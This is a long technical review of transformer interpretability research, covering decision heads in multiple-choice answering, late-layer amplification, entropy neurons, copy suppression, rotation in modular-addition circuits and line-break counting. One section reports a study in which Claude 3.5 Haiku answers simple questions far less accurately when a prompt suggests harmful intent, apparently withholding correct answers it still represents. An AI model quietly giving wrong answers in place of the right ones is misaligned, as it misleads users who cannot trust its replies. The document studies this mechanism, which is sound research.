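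The selected heads attend to the persuasive passage, especially the name of the wrong answer, whose tokens each receive about six times as much attention as the passage's average token. But over half of their attention to the passage goes to ordinary words. They can't depend entirely on the name, because appeals that described the answer without naming it, for example by calling Herodotus "the Father of History", still misled the models in 21–39% of cases. The same decision heads had the largest effects for these appeals.

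The decision heads respond to evidence as well as persuasion. In another test, added context supplied evidence for an answer that the model previously couldn't have determined, so it was right to change its choice. L17H24 in Llama 3 and L29H11 in Gemma 3 again had the largest effects of any head. Misleading appeals seem to act through a pathway that ordinary evidence also uses.

Sun and colleagues also made the models harder to persuade by training a small correction to how the decision heads compute their keys, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. On new questions, accuracy under persuasion rose by 12 to 41 percentage points, and the models kept at least 95% of their decisions on prompts without appeals. The same kind of correction to random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. All of these experiments used multiple-choice prompts, so the pathway may differ when a model writes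 a free answer.

### A harmful framing and the right answer

A statement of harmful intent can also change an answer by redirecting attention. In a study published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option questions. When a statement before the question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, still scored 100%.

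The researchers considered three explanations. In a harmful context, the model might represent the wrong option as true. The heads that normally fetch the answer might still fetch the right one, but a later layer might reverse it. Or those heads might no longer attend to the right option.

The first explanation failed in most cases, because an internal signal for correct answers was still stronger on the right option about 93% of the time. Late reversal did not fit either, because the heads were already attending less to the right option, often less than to the wrong one.

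To explain the loss of attention, the researchers used a method from Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. If the state at the reading position is a sum of features $f_a$ and the state at an option is a sum of features $g_b$, the attention score is a sum over pairs:

$$x_t^\top W_{QK}\,x_j = \sum_{a,b} f_a^\top W_{QK}\,g_b .$$

Each pair of query and key signals can raise or lower the attention score. Under the harmful framing, the usual pairing of a query for an answer with a key for correctness still raised the score, but refusal-related signals in the query combined with harm-related signals in the keys to lower it. The refusal signal barely interacted directly with the correctness signal. The model could therefore still represent which answer was right but fail to retrieve it.

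The best evidence that this caused the errors is an experiment in which the researchers counteracted the interference in the queries of some middle-layer heads. Attention moved back to the right option, and accuracy rose to 93%. Changing queries can affect the output only through attention, so the result favors redirected attention over a later reversal as the explanation.

The explanation is less complete for the keys. Reducing the harm-related signal on the correct option did not reliably restore the answer, perhaps because several such signals contribute. Anthropic presents the study as preliminary, comparable to results shared at a lab meeting.

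With two options, an accuracy of 48.1% is close to chance. A model that consistently identified the right answer and then chose the other one would score near zero. The accuracy fits the finding that the two options received similar amounts of attention, but the model may also have withheld the right answer on about half of the questions and answered the rest normally.

### When is redirecting a better description than rotating?

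When a persuasive appeal succeeds, the decision head, L17H24, copies a different vector from a different position, rather than turning a vector that favours Magellan towards Columbus. The lines from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to two of its corners are about 109 degrees apart, so the switch produces a large turn within a well-defined subspace. This could look like a rotation to someone who saw only the head's output. But if the experimenter holds the head's attention fixed, much of the appeal's effect disappears, whereas a component that rotated the state directly would still have its effect.

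The earlier component that redirects the head may do so by rotating the state. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* attributes high attention to features in queries and keys aligning within small subspaces. In Chinchilla, the queries and keys of a correct letter head share a three-dimensional subspace, so a component could turn the query away from the key for A and towards the key for C. This would both rotate the state relative to that subspace and redirect the head. It might change nothing within the subspace that separates the answers' logits.

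The routing feature can't rotate, because it is a single number that can only rise or fall. The signal from one part of an S-inhibition head also has only one dimension, and it switches between the two names by moving along a line. So "redirecting" describes both cases better than "rotating".

Partial shifts of attention could also separate the two roles. Suppose a head's outputs for options A and B are $v_A$ and $v_B$, measured from the centre of a regular tetrahedron and both of length 1. If the head moves a share $w$ of its attention from A to B, its output is

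$$(1-w)\,v_A + w\,v_B ,$$

which follows the straight edge between the two corners. Halfway along, its length is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58. A rotation from A to B would follow an arc and keep the length at 1. The near ties that Sun and colleagues excluded would be a good place to look for this difference.

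## Do late layers only amplify a decision already made?

In Llama 3, the decision head that Sun and colleagues studied is in layer 17, and nearly half of the model's 32 layers come after it. If those later layers only amplify the decision, they will widen the lead of whichever option is ahead after layer 17, and that option will be the final answer.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) follows the answer through the layers of Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. It uses MMLU exam questions, HellaSwag and a copying task. In the copying task, the prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is and lists four colours, so the model only has to find the right letter. All three models did well above chance on every task, and the analysis covers only questions they answered correctly.

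### Where the choice appears and where its lead grows

To find where the model chooses its answer, the researchers reordered the options in each question so that the right letter was A in one version and B in another. They ran the model on the A version but, after a chosen layer, replaced the whole state at the last token with the state from the B version. In Olmo, which has 32 layers, this switched the answer to B from layer 24 onwards. Replacing the state at earlier layers had almost no effect, apart from a small one at layers 22 and 23 on HellaSwag. A single attention head in layer 24 was responsible for the switch. The researchers describe the decisive layers, between one and three per model, as middle layers, though layer 24 is three quarters of the way through Olmo.

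They also used vocabulary projection, often called the logit lens. This applies the final normalisation and the unembedding $W_U$ to the state after any layer $\ell$, as if the model stopped there:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\text{Norm}(x_\ell).$$

By this measure, the correct letter's score in Olmo rose most at layers 26 and 29. Layer 31 raised the logits of all tokens together, which didn't change the probabilities.

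Projecting the outputs of individual components showed where the lead came from. At layer 29, the MLP layer raised all the answer letters about equally, so it didn't help choose between them. Attention heads in layers 26, 27 and 29 widened the lead. In each layer, only one to four of the 32 heads wrote noticeably towards any letter, although weaker heads could together contribute a sizeable share. As with Chinchilla's "amplification heads", the heads' late position alone doesn't show that they amplify.

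The chosen letter's lead can change a great deal without a change in accuracy. Olmo was about as accurate without worked examples in the prompt as with three of them, but with the examples, the last three layers pushed the chosen letter far above every other token, and it took nearly all the probability. During training, the base version of Olmo learned the copying task between 80,000 and 100,000 steps, when the gaps between the letters were still small. The gaps then widened over the remaining half a million steps. Choosing a letter and becoming confident in it therefore seem to be partly separate.

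### Why the two methods point to different layers

Patching points to layer 24 and projection to layers 26 and 29 because the two methods detect different things. Patching detects any information in the state that the remaining layers can turn into an answer, while projection detects only what the unembedding can already read. If the head in layer 24 writes the choice in directions that the unembedding doesn't read, and the next few layers move it into directions it can read, patching will detect the choice at layer 24 and projection will detect it later. For this reason, Wiegreffe and colleagues treat a low projected score in an early layer as uninformative.

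Projection also can't show what causes the answer, and Barez and colleagues call the method correlational. They describe a token that enters the top 20 halfway through a 12-layer model and is "progressively amplified" until it ranks first. This is a looser sense of "amplified", because a token that rises to first from a lower rank must replace another token at the top.

Patching has the opposite weakness. It shows little about how the lead grows once the state carries the choice, because replacing the state at any later layer also switches the answer.

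Patching layer 24 makes the last position favour B, although the right option is still A in the rest of the prompt. The late heads then support B, so their output depends on the preference they receive. This would happen if they amplified that preference, but also if they used it to read a label from the prompt. If layer 24 wrote "second option", a late head could use that as its query, attend to the second line and copy its label. Both versions of the prompt have B on the second line, so the patch can't distinguish between the two explanations.

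Another of their patches supports the idea that late layers read out the answer. They copied states from a prompt with the labels A to D into one with the labels 1 to 4, keeping the right option in the same place. The key layer was 29 here, not 24. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the option's place in the list and layer 29 the label found there. This would agree with Wong and colleagues, whose probes tracked the winning option first and its letter later. A direct test would repeat the original patch while freezing the late heads' attention, because a head that reads out the label would then still fetch A.

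### When the leading label changes late

Prompts that use random letters such as Q, Z, R and X as labels provide clearer evidence that some late layers do more than amplify. Olmo and Qwen first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, although none of these was a label in the prompt. They then switched abruptly to the correct labels, Olmo at layer 29 and Qwen at layer 23 of 28. Layers that only amplified would have strengthened A to D instead. When the labels were 1 to 4, the scores for A to D stayed negligible.

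The patching results make it unlikely that the right label was present earlier in a form that projection misses. When Wiegreffe and colleagues copied Olmo's state from a prompt with random letters into a prompt with ordinary ones, the copied state decisively promoted the random letter only from layer 29. Before that, the state at the last position didn't carry the letter in a form that the remaining layers could use. The model's weights can't specify which random letter labels an option, so some component has to retrieve it from the prompt. The late layers therefore seem to read out the label, even if the choice of option was already settled.

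In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) question whether the model settles on an option early. They used a tuned lens, which passes each layer's state through a linear map trained to make its predictions match the final ones. This helps with directions that the unembedding can't yet read. In Pythia-6.9B, the letters A to D reached the top ranks in the first half of the network, but the leading letter kept changing through the later layers. On a sentiment task, "positive" led on average until the last layer.

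These results are ranks averaged over many questions, so they don't show how often the leader changed on a single question. The choice of model may also matter. Chinchilla's 7-billion-parameter version scored near chance when it had to answer with a letter, and a model like that may have no early decision to amplify. Wiegreffe and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing models that could do the task.

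Gupta and colleagues also patched states from the sentiment task into exam questions. The model still answered with a letter when they patched early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched layers past a transition point. This is good causal evidence that the set of possible answers becomes fixed before the output, but it doesn't show when the model chooses between them.

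Late layers can replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) cites work in which prompts contained misleading examples. Accuracy read from the intermediate layers peaked partway through the network and then fell, a drop that pure amplification can't produce.

### Neurons that turn confidence up or down

Late layers can shrink a lead as well as enlarge it, as entropy neurons do through normalisation. Stolfo and colleagues studied this effect on repeated text.

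Researchers gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. The model predicts each next token in the copy with high confidence. During the copy, the researchers capped the strongest entropy neuron at its average activation over the original passage. The entropy of the output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, fell by up to 70%. The neuron had therefore been making the model's predictions much less confident.

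Earlier heads control this neuron. When the researchers disabled three heads that detect repetition, by making them attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation dropped almost to its level on the first copy. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increased the loss where the model was right but prevented large losses where the model was confidently wrong. In one case the model wrongly gave a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron weakened that prediction.

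Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Because the change differs between tokens, these neurons can alter which token ranks first as well as the model's confidence. One in Pythia-410M suppressed common tokens and promoted rare ones, yet moved the output closer to the overall token frequencies. The researchers infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often.

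Later work supports the account of entropy neurons but suggests they may do more than adjust the model's confidence. Baroni and colleagues found that GPT-2 Medium became overconfident without normalisation, and its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The loss of entropy neurons probably explains only part of this, because the other components must also adapt to states of varying length.

*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these neurons affect which answer a model gives, using prompts that contradicted what the model had learned. One prompt states that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, then repeats the start of that sentence for the model to finish. Phi-1.5 normally answered "English", but it answered "Japanese" after the researchers replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons with their averages.

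Such switches were rare. When Phi-1.5 had originally given the answer it learned in training, 0.4% of its answers switched to the one in the prompt, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. When it had given neither answer, 2.5% switched to the one in the prompt, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. The largest shift towards the prompt in any model was 6.2%, in Llama-3-8B.

Entropy neurons mostly adjust confidence, but they can also change the model's top answer when two answers are nearly tied. Rescaling the logits can't reorder them, so these changes must come from the neurons' small direct effects on particular tokens, or from a fixed bias that some models add after normalising the state.

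*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions and found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with very similar properties. If the two versions differ in confidence, these neurons are probably not the reason.

### A head that suppresses the leading token

Some attention heads also lower the score of a leading token. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, in *Copy Suppression*. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components tend to predict "love" again, and this head reduces that tendency, which helps "war" become the top prediction.

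1. Earlier components copy "love" from the text and raise its score at the last position.
2. The head's query carries this prediction, so the head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. Its OV circuit lowers the logit of the token it attends to.

McDougall and colleagues found this pattern in the head's weights. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, a query consisting only of the prediction of a token matched that token's own key best. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, attending to a token made it one of the ten tokens the head suppressed most.

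They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how much of its direct effect on the output remained across ordinary web text. Copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the effect. This is stronger evidence for a role than most heads have, because it covers the kind of text the model was trained on rather than one narrow task. The result doesn't explain when the head suppresses strongly or weakly.

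Like an amplifier's output, the head's output depends on the model's current preference, but it reduces that preference instead of strengthening it. The head can suppress a predicted token only if that token appears earlier in the text. If "love" leads "war" by one logit, lowering "love" by half a logit leaves it ahead, while lowering it by two puts "war" ahead. The same mechanism can therefore reduce confidence or change the answer, depending on its strength.

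Copy suppression also makes it harder to measure the effects of other heads. Removing a head that copies a name also weakens the suppression of that name, and McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in GPT-2 Small's name task to this. Patrawala and colleagues found that whole layers can also partly oppose the layer before them, so a rising score for the answer may be the net result of some late components raising it and others lowering it.

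### A growing state makes old signals weaker

The state's own length also affects how strongly an early decision counts at the output. In many models it grows roughly exponentially over much of the network. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the average growth is about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. Over those 36 layers the state becomes

$$1.045^{36} \approx 4.9$$

times as long. A component in layer 5 that favours answer A writes a vector whose length never changes by itself. By layer 41, normalisation has reduced its influence to about a fifth of what it was.

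Later components must keep adding support for A just to preserve its normalised lead. In GPT-2 XL, they would have to increase the raw lead by 4.5% in each layer. A head that does this looks like an amplifier from its raw output alone, even though A's normalised lead has not grown. Vocabulary projection avoids this mistake because it normalises each state before projecting it.

The growth seems to come mostly from the weights. Heads in later layers of GPT-2 XL have larger OV matrices, and some later MLP layers produce larger outputs even when given random vectors of a standard size. One plausible reason is that a component receives only the normalised state, which makes it hard to calculate how large a vector would cancel an old signal. Writing new signals at a larger scale makes the old ones matter less without cancelling them. In some models, though, the state shrinks over part of the network.

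Baroni and colleagues' models without normalisation provide later evidence that state length and normalisation are linked. In ordinary GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's state jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at an early layer. In the version without normalisation, it stays between about 300 and 500. The researchers had added a training penalty for uneven lengths, but they saw the same difference between the models without it.

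### Do trained interventions show that the model amplifies?

Researchers can also train a small addition to the state and examine how it improves the answers. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze a model and used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train a single steering vector, which they added to the state after one chosen layer at every token.

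In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the original model and a fully trained one. Only normalisation and the unembedding follow that layer, so the vector can only raise or lower the probabilities of particular tokens. It mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer. Starting the original model's answer with "To" improved its accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's benefit. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector raised the probability of "Step", and the effect was weaker.

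A vector one layer earlier helped more, and the researchers traced its path through the last layer. In Qwen, adding it after the attention heads, so that only the MLP layer and the unembedding received it, kept over half of its benefit. Adding it only to the values of one head restored the rest. This did not require the head to attend anywhere in particular. Attention weights sum to one, so adding the same vector $v$ to the values at every position gives

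$$\sum_j A_{tj}\,W_{OV}(x_j + v) = \sum_j A_{tj}\,W_{OV}\,x_j + W_{OV}\,v .$$

The last term does not depend on the attention pattern. A new vector trained just after the heads worked equally well, which confirms that attention wasn't needed. In Llama, adding the vector after the heads kept about 70% of its benefit, and no single head accounted for the rest.

These vectors don't amplify in the sense used for circuits. An amplifier's output would depend on which token already leads, but the last-layer vector pushes towards "To" either way. The experiments are good evidence that a small push near the output can improve a long answer by changing how it begins. They don't show that any of the model's own heads or MLP layers amplify a choice.

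Li and Chen (2026), in *Learning to Decide, Not to Reason*, make a more direct claim of amplification. Their intervention, DecSteer, is a small network that reads the state at eight depths and adds a vector that depends on what it reads. Leaving out a few details, it computes

$$x' = x + g(x)\,W_2\,\phi\big(W_1\,\text{Norm}(x)\big),$$

where $W_1$ compresses the state to 64 numbers, $\phi$ is a nonlinear function, $W_2$ turns the result back into a full vector, and $g$ is a gate that controls its size. Unlike a fixed vector, DecSteer could in principle read the current preference and enlarge it.

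Li and Chen trained DecSteer on correct answers while keeping the language model frozen. On LiveMath, a set of hard multiple-choice mathematics problems, 35 training examples raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B from 22.4% to 80.9%. A logit-lens reading showed the right answer only in the last one to six layers, both with and without DecSteer. DecSteer made the answer's signal in those layers 3.4 times as strong in Qwen3.5-4B, 5.1 times in Llama-3.2-3B and 6.4 times in Qwen3.5-0.8B, the weakest of the three models. Li and Chen conclude that DecSteer amplifies an answer pathway the model already has.

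The signal they measured belongs to the right answer, which was usually not the leading one. When prompted to answer directly, the original Qwen3.5-4B got 38.7% of the problems right, compared with 80.7% for DecSteer. DecSteer must have changed the answer on at least 42% of the problems, whereas an amplifier would have strengthened the wrong answers. On 43 of the 124 problems, DecSteer was right even though all eight answers sampled from the original model were wrong. Li and Chen describe such answers as "injected rather than selected", which is hard to reconcile with pure amplification.

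The logit lens doesn't rule out an early injection either. DecSteer could write the answer in directions that the unembedding can't read, and later layers could translate it, as they may do with the output of Olmo's layer 24. Patching the state at each depth from a run with DecSteer into a run without it would show the earliest depth at which the state is enough to produce the new answer.

What DecSteer learned is also uncertain. With the same training, the 0.8-billion-parameter model reached 70.7% on these problems without written reasoning. The gain persisted on problems released after the training data, so memorising can't explain it. But the operator may have learned a cue in how the options are written. In that case, the late layers would be giving an answer based on the cue, with no earlier mathematical decision to amplify.

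The larger factor in the weakest model may partly reflect a lower starting value. In a hypothetical example, raising a probability from 20% to 68% multiplies it by 3.4, while raising one from 10% to 64% multiplies it by 6.4, even though the increases are similar, at 48 and 54 points. With only three models from two families, it is difficult to separate this effect from a real difference in how the models use their late layers. Showing that the model's own heads cause the strengthening would require ablating them while keeping DecSteer's added vectors fixed.

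## Do any circuits perform a rotation in the exact sense?

When a model represents a quantity, such as a number, on a circle or another curve in its state, a circuit that rotates the quantity should turn it by an angle predictable from the input. This is a stricter test than finding that a direction has turned, since any two directions have some angle between them. The best candidates come from arithmetic and character counting.

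### Adding numbers by adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer without normalisation on modular addition, where sums wrap around at 113 as hours do at 12 on a clock. For example, 50 + 80 gives 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. They trained the model on 30% of all pairs of numbers, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

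The model's embeddings place each number on several circles at once. On a circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The heads and the MLP layer then combine the two numbers' positions:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos w_k(a+b)\\ \sin w_k(a+b)\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\cos w_k b & -\sin w_k b\\ \sin w_k b & \cos w_k b\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\cos w_k a\\ \sin w_k a\end{pmatrix}.$$

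These are the angle-addition formulas for sine and cosine. The matrix is a rotation by the angle $w_k b$, so adding $b$ rotates the vector for $a$ by an angle that depends only on $b$.

The model uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with frequency 14, adding one is a turn of 44.6°. After removing full turns, 50 is at 70.1° and 80 is at 328.1°. These angles add up to 398.2°, which is equivalent to 38.2°, the angle for 17. The formula gives a horizontal coordinate of 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) = 0.786, the cosine of 38.2°.

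The output layer compares this angle with the angle of every candidate answer $c$:

$$\text{logit}_c \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos w_k(a+b-c).$$

One circle isn't enough to identify the right answer, because 25 is only 3.2° from 17 on it. But 25 is far from 17 on some of the other circles. If all five circles had a weight of 1, the right answer would score 5 and 25 would score 1.4.

Much of the evidence comes from the weights. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, reproduce the matrix that maps MLP neurons to logits with an error below 0.55% of the matrix's size. The formula explains 93–98% of the variance in the neurons' output along these directions. Keeping only these ten directions halved the model's loss, while removing them raised the loss above that of uniform guessing.

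This differs in one respect from the pure form of rotation defined earlier, in which a component adds the difference between the old vector and the rotated one. Nanda and colleagues could delete the path that carries the old state around the MLP layer without losing accuracy, so the layer writes the whole rotated vector itself.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer that learns to use the same scheme, adding angles, for modular multiplication. This works because multiplying powers of a number adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which equals 5.

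### The pizza algorithm

A network can also add on a circle without multiplying sines and cosines. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the method above the "clock" and described a rival, the "pizza". The rival first averages the two numbers' vectors:

$$\tfrac12(\mathbf{E}_a+\mathbf{E}_b) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

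The average lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the line's direction depends only on the sum. The MLP layer then doubles the angle, using the approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$. The resulting logits are

$$\text{logit}_c \approx \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c).$$

The first factor distinguishes the two algorithms. On an ordinary clock face, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both give 1. The clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases, but the pizza algorithm gives it 0.97 for the first sum and 0.26 for the second. If the two numbers are opposite each other, their average is the centre of the circle. A single pizza circle therefore can't distinguish the pair 1 and 7 from the pair 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10.

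Zhong and colleagues therefore tested whether the correct answer's logit varied with the difference between the inputs. They trained one network with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed at a constant value, both using numbers modulo 59. The measure runs from 0, where the difference accounts for all the variation, to 1, where it accounts for none. The ordinary network scored 0.85 and the fixed-attention network scored 0.17. When they kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network's embeddings, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula 75%.

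The pizza algorithm rotates the vector to the correct angle but also shrinks it by an amount that depends on the inputs. Many networks did neither, and only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had embeddings that met the researchers' standard for a circle.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the clock and the pizza are separate algorithms in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including the two that Zhong and colleagues used. In those two designs, the inputs to the first layer of neurons mostly formed the filled disc that results from adding two points on a circle. The clock model that Zhong and colleagues had published showed the same disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the exact clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

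This doesn't contradict all of Nanda and colleagues' evidence. They found the angle sum in the neurons' output, whereas the disc appears before the neurons' nonlinear step, which could produce the angle sum from the disc. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that the logits formed a ring with some width, not a perfect circle, because the vector's length still varied with the difference between the inputs. So the angle is close to exact in these networks, but the length is less so.

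### Numbers on a helix in language models

Small networks trained only on addition might use methods that language models don't. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that each number's state follows a generalised helix, made of a straight line and four circles:

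$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right].$$

The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, and the one with period 2 tracks whether the number is odd or even. In 37 + 48, the last digits are at 252° and 288° on the circle with period 10. These angles add up to 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, 37 and 48 are at 133.2° and 172.8°, which add up to 306°, the position of 85.

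To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they changed the first number in a sum and replaced the model's state at that number with the fitted helix for the original number. They measured how much this replacement raised the logit of the original answer. The table gives the average rise at the best layer.

| What they patched in | Rise in the right answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The actual state | 8.34 |
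| Helix with nine terms | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix carries about 86% of the effect of the full state, more than the first nine principal components, which are the directions in which the states vary most. It did worse than those components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so it probably doesn't capture all of the model's information about numbers.

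At the last position, where GPT-J predicts the answer, a helix for the sum also fits the state well. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers' helices there. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the step that multiplies the sines and cosines. Their patching identifies the inputs and output of the addition, but it doesn't show that the layers in between rotate one helix by the other, since other calculations could produce the same result.

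### A circle that the model doesn't turn

Language models also represent the months on a circle, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B doesn't rotate around it to find the month six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 in the same way as it adds ordinary numbers, and later layers convert 14 to February. A rotation would instead start at August, at 240°, and turn by 180° to reach February, at 60°.

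They tested this by patching part of the state from questions about months into ordinary addition prompts. If the model rotated the circle of months, sums of 3 and 15 would produce the same state, because both mean March. But the patched model gave different numbers for them. It gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, including some where it added an extra 100, and it never answered with a month. The model had combined the two inputs by layer 18, but the circle of months appeared at the last position only in layers 22 to 25.

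The addition itself still seems to involve turning around circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues traced it to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18's MLP. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the others in that MLP reduced it only to 86%.

These neurons fill part of the gap that Kantamneni and Tegmark left. The clock algorithm requires multiplication, and each neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of the state. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, roughly 17 of the 28 neurons took one reading mainly from the starting point and the other from the number to add. The neurons fall into groups by period, and each group's outputs add up to a vector at the correct angle. To find the time four hours after 18:00, the group with period 10 should add 288° for the 8 in 18 to 144° for the 4. The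 sum is 432°, which is equivalent to 72°, the position of the final 2 in 22.

Feucht and colleagues also set the angles at layer 18 to those of a different sum. They had found the circles using only ordinary addition, but the same intervention moved the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours towards the predicted ones. They had to make the circles' vectors ten times as long as normal to get this effect. The shift supports the predicted angles, but the need for longer vectors suggests that the model also uses information these circles don't capture.

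### How a model turns one count to match another

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku performs a more natural task, predicting where each line ends in text with a fixed line width. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has used 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

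The model has to work out the number of characters used so far and the width of earlier lines, because tokens don't come with a character count. Heads in the first two layers estimate the characters used from the number and length of the tokens since the last line break. The average states for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions hold 95% of their variance. At line breaks, a similar curve represents the width of the line that has just ended.

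Certain attention heads, called boundary heads, compare the two. A simplified version with a single circle shows how. Suppose each character corresponds to an angle $\theta$, so that a count of $i$ sits at $i\theta$ and a width of $k$ at $k\theta$. If the head's QK circuit turns the count by a further $\varepsilon$ characters, the attention score for the line break is proportional to

$$\cos\big((k - i - \varepsilon)\,\theta\big).$$

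The score is highest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain. If, for illustration, each character adds 2° and $\varepsilon$ is 5, the rotation moves a count of 45 from 90° to 100°, where it matches a width of 50. The same 10° rotation matches a count of 75 with a width of 80, so one fixed matrix works for any line width. If each count were a single number along a line, the head could only multiply the count by the width, and the product would keep growing as the line filled up instead of peaking near the end.

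The turn is visible in the weights. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for each character count and line width and compared the probe directions. In the residual stream, each count matched the equal width best, but with a cosine of only about 0.25. After a boundary head's QK circuit transformed the directions, each count matched a slightly larger width, with a cosine of nearly 1. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

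A single boundary head gives an ambiguous signal. The simplified score has the same value at equal distances on either side of its peak, and one of the real heads gave similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining. Other heads turn the count by different amounts, so their outputs change most over different ranges, such as 10 to 20 remaining characters for one head and 5 to 15 for another. Each head's output lies almost along a line, but together the outputs trace a curve in two dimensions that separates all the distances.

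The rotation takes place inside the QK circuit, where it determines how much the boundary head attends to the line break. No step in this process writes the rotated count back into the residual stream. In the terms used for multiple-choice circuits, the character-counting heads redirect the boundary head, whose rotation determines which counts have this effect.

### What the interventions confirmed

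Removing the six-dimensional subspace for the character count greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. In the "aluminum" example, the researchers replaced the average state for 42 characters with the average for other counts, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they limited the replacement to the six dimensions. Changing the later estimate of the characters remaining also changed this prediction.

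They also used the circuit to construct an illusion. Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks a position in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the example, without changing the length of the line, drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they inserted had only a moderate effect, and pairs that drew more attention away from the line break tended to disrupt the prediction more. This is good evidence that the heads matter for counting, although a line-width head was later found to have several functions.

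These experiments changed the counts or the text, but not the angle by which a boundary head rotates the count representation. A more direct test would be to edit the head's QK matrix to give it a different offset and check whether its attention peaks at the new distance.

It is also uncertain how exact the rotation is. Gurnee and colleagues show that a linear map can move every point on an evenly spaced curve of this general kind to the next point. But Haiku represents large counts less finely than small ones, so a fixed angle should cover more characters when the count is large. Evenly spaced circles explain up to 10% less of the curve's variance than the same number of principal components, so they describe the curve well but imperfectly.

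### Why a predicted angle is stronger evidence

Suppose a researcher finds that the direction separating two groups of states differs by 70° between two prompts. Almost any change to the model's processing could cause this. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are usually close to 90° apart, so a large angle may only mean that the two directions are weakly related.

A rotation that follows from the weights is much easier to prove wrong. In Nanda and colleagues' network, raising one input by 1 must turn the vector on the first circle by 44.6° and the vector on each other circle by its own fixed angle. It must also raise the answer by 1, even for pairs the model never saw in training. We can predict from the boundary heads' weights how far from the end of the line each head should respond most. On actual text, the heads' attention peaked at different distances, and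 their ranges overlapped as the weights had suggested.

The evidence from addition in pretrained models is weaker, because no one has derived the whole rotation from the weights. This matters because a model can represent something as a circle without computing by rotation. Llama clearly represents the months as a circle, but computes the answer elsewhere.

### Counting in other models

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a later study of line breaking in other models, found features that respond most at particular positions in a line, as Gurnee and colleagues had. It also found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks. These results support the account of how models represent the count, but they don't test whether the models' attention heads rotate that representation.

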